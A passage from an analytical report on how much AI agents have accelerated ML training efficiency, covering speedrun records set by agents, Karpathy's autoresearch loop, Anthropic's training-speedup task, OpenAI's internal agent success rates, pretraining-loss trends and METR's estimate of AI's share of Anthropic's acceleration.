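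The reasoning models of mid-2025 struggled with these tasks even with detailed hints. That was a poor result, because the ideas were already public and known to work, and an agent doing original research would also have to come up with the ideas.

Less than a year later, agents had helped to set four records in the contest itself:

| Agent | Developer | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Hiverge AI | How the chips share the work, and the shortcut connections between layers |
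| Locus | Intology | Fused the kernel that computes the loss |
| Aster | Aster Lab | How a kernel reads memory |
| Station | Dualverse AI | The minimum size of the training steps, and the use of shorter texts for part of the run |

Station also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR considered all four real improvements, but not deep ones. None was a new idea on the level of Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that a human contestant introduced in the third record. Most recent human records were no deeper, though, and shallow ideas can shorten training a lot. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch tool for attention. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21x of the 31x.

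Each of the four records also credits a person, and METR could not tell how much that person directed the agent, how many attempts failed or how much compute the search used. METR (2026) added in a July discussion of such contests that people mostly report successes, which makes the results hard to generalise.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried a simpler arrangement in early 2026 with a program called autoresearch. Its starting code came from nanochat, his project for training small chat models cheaply, which skilled people had been tuning by hand for months. The agent repeats the following loop:

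1. It edits the training file, the only file it may change.
2. It trains a 12-layer model for five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts held-out text, in bits per byte. This is the number of bits needed to store each byte of the text with the help of the model's predictions, so lower is better.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved and restores the old file if it did not.

Scoring per byte rather than per token stops the agent from improving its score just by changing how the text is split into tokens. A faster kernel also helps, because the model gets through more text within the five-minute limit. The limit also creates a bias, because the loop will reject a change that slows learning at first but helps later.

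The agent found around 20 improvements in about 700 experiments. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, and the time needed to train it to GPT-2's quality fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Testing the edits on this larger model was a useful check because, with 700 comparisons against the same held-out text, a few were likely to look better by luck.

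One of the improvements fixed a problem that nanochat's maintainers had missed. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, a set of parameters called value embeddings had no regularisation, which normally keeps parameters from growing too large.

The gain is modest compared with earlier human progress. Training GPT-2 took 168 hours and cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat had already cut the cost to $48. At $2 per chip-hour, the 11% reduction saves about $3.50 per run on eight H100s. Seven hundred five-minute experiments on one H100 would cost about $117 at the same price, excluding language-model fees, so the search would pay for itself after about 33 runs. For a model trained only once, the search would make sense only if the improvements carried over to a larger model.

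Fortune (2026) reports that some critics saw little new in autoresearch. Its loop resembles those of TVM and Google's TPU tuners. But those systems could choose only among options that engineers had listed, so they would have missed an oversight like the missing regularisation. Nobody measured how much a skilled person would have found with the same 700 experiments.

### Anthropic's training task

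Anthropic gives its models a similar task, but with much slower starting code. The model has to make an unoptimised program that trains a small language model using only CPUs run as fast as possible. The score is the speedup over the original program. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

Anthropic reports the average speedup in the system cards it publishes with new models. It rose from about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 16.5x for Claude Opus 4.5 that November and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

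These scores are good evidence that the models became much better at this sort of programming, but they are of very little use for estimating how much faster Anthropic could train Claude. If the original program uses one of a processor's eight cores, handles one number at a time where the processor could handle four, and spends a third of its time on work it could skip, fixing all three problems makes it 8 × 4 × 1.5 = 48 times faster. A laboratory's engineers fixed problems like these in their own code years ago.

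The hardware also limits how much faster a run can get. If a large run already uses its chips at 40% of their full arithmetic speed, perfect code for the same calculation could be at most 2.5 times as fast. In practice the speedup would be smaller, because chips have to wait for one another. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini came from code that was already well tuned. To go beyond the limit, an agent would have to change what the run computes.

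Speedups multiply, so a 52x speedup is a little less than three successive 4x speedups, and does not represent 13 times the work of one. There is also no reason to think that each successive 4x speedup takes the same effort.

Anthropic has not treated high scores on such tasks as proof that its models can do its research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says that this model is also far from able to replace them.

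### Why small gains may not scale

An agent could avoid the limit on tuned code by finding a better training recipe, as autoresearch partly did. But a recipe that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

Some gains shrink in larger models because the parts of a model don't all grow at the same rate. To compute the loss, a model must first score every token in its vocabulary, which it does in its final layer. The smallest GPT-2 model represents each token as 768 numbers and has a vocabulary of 50,257, so this layer has 38.6 million parameters, or 31% of its total. In a 100-billion-parameter model with 10,000 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 200,000, it would be 2%. Speeding up the final layer is therefore valuable in the speedrun but would barely be noticeable in the larger model.

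Other gains depend on the length of the run. The best step-size schedule for a 90-second run may be wrong for a three-month run. Large runs also have problems that never come up on eight chips, such as training that becomes unstable after weeks or networks that cannot move data between chips fast enough.

Still, some discoveries carry over to large models. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon after it appeared in the speedrun. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer. A short test on a small model would tend to undervalue such innovations.

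An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) shows how hard it is to extrapolate. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, which one H100 could perform in under three hours at full speed, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

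They doubt that the same split holds for large models. A small model can store little, so the choice of training data matters a great deal, whereas a large one can learn from a bigger and messier collection. Much of the research on model design, including FlashAttention, was valuable because it made large runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot measure.

Patel and Han also cite a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by filtering the text differently, training a model, and checking whether it does better. If so, agents may improve training more by choosing data than by tuning the kernels and settings they have mostly worked on in public.

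### What agents do inside OpenAI

Laboratories have better evidence than these contests, because their agents work on the real training programs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often coding agents finished tasks for its researchers without human help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Rates for longer tasks had risen a lot since the spring:

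| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 25% figure is closest to the work of KernelEvolve or AlphaEvolve, but it looks low beside their results. One reason is that those systems had an evaluator and many attempts. Another is that serving code has to work with the rest of a large system, and a quick automatic test may miss problems there.

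An agent that monitors a training run overnight saves a researcher's time. If it detects a failure early, it also saves hours of wasted chip time, but it does not shorten a run that is going well.

OpenAI's success rates have their own uncertainties. According to a September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before that report needed at least one human intervention.

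By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every working day of its research staff, and researchers were running more experiments than ever, partly because OpenAI had more chips. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not increase as much as these figures. The tasks that agents do badly take up a growing share of people's time, which is Amdahl's law applied to research.

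Running the agents also takes chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported that some OpenAI researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That would rent about 480 H100s for the day at $2 an hour each. The agents presumably cost OpenAI less than its list prices, but a full account of what they save would have to subtract that cost.

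### The falling cost of a benchmark score

All of these savings are small compared with the general trend. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

A cost that falls 13-fold in a year falls by about 0.7% a day. At that rate, the 1% saving on Gemini equals a day and a half of the trend, and autoresearch's 11% saving equals about 16 days. The 60% gain in throughput that Meta reported for inference on its advertising models would equal a little over two months. These comparisons give only a sense of scale, since the trend concerns the cost of using language models and two of the three savings were in training.

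How fast costs fall depends heavily on what is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, including one by Epoch that token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study looked at the expected cost of a correct answer, which fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder problems of AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students.

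These costs are falling because developers train smaller models to do what only larger ones could do before, chips improve, serving software uses them more efficiently, and competition cuts profit margins. A price series cannot separate these causes, let alone show which software improvements came from an AI system.

AI-written optimisations can hardly have caused most of the steep fall in prices in 2024 and early 2025, when the best-documented AI contributions at Google saved a percent or two of its computing. In 2026 agents were writing far more of the code and may have caused a much larger share of the decline, but no published figure separates their contribution from other causes.

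### Pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

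If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and 17% a year at the later rate.

The sevenfold ratio is so high largely because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reinforcement learning after pretraining, which this measure leaves out. Since 2022, loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, so the recent rate is three or four times the average.

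Measurement may also explain part of the acceleration. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer method packs more text into each token, which makes each one harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If so, the change would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerated the later acceleration. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

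*gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), proposes an explanation that doesn't involve AI systems doing research. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect almost together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around that time, code-named Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, only that other explanations have to improve on it.

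This explanation fits the long flat stretch before the break better than one based on AI assistance alone. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A few more models would help settle the matter, as would data from other developers. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

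### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The only outside estimate of AI's share concerns general progress in Anthropic's models. It does not cover OpenAI or the cost of training. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

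Both numbers are uncertain. The acceleration could be from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on the benchmark analysis, and the estimate drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

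In September, Anthropic had written in the system card for Opus 5.5 that its measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The two statements are compatible, because if progress doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8x.

Two critics think 80% is too high. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nobody credited that doubling to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 could be the same effect arriving later. METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that AI assistance became the main factor only afterwards.

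Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to how METR divides the credit. Ideas are worth little without chips to test them on, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Progress doubles if both inputs double but rises only to 1.46x if labour alone doubles, so labour alone accounts for less than half of the increase. With this adjustment, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. Part of the disagreement is about accounting, because one could credit AI with the extra chips if Anthropic bought them only because AI had made them worth buying.

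None of these estimates measures how much AI has reduced the computation needed for a training run. A laboratory could measure this with Patel and Han's method, by training models of several sizes with and without the changes that agents proposed and comparing the computation each needs to reach the same quality.
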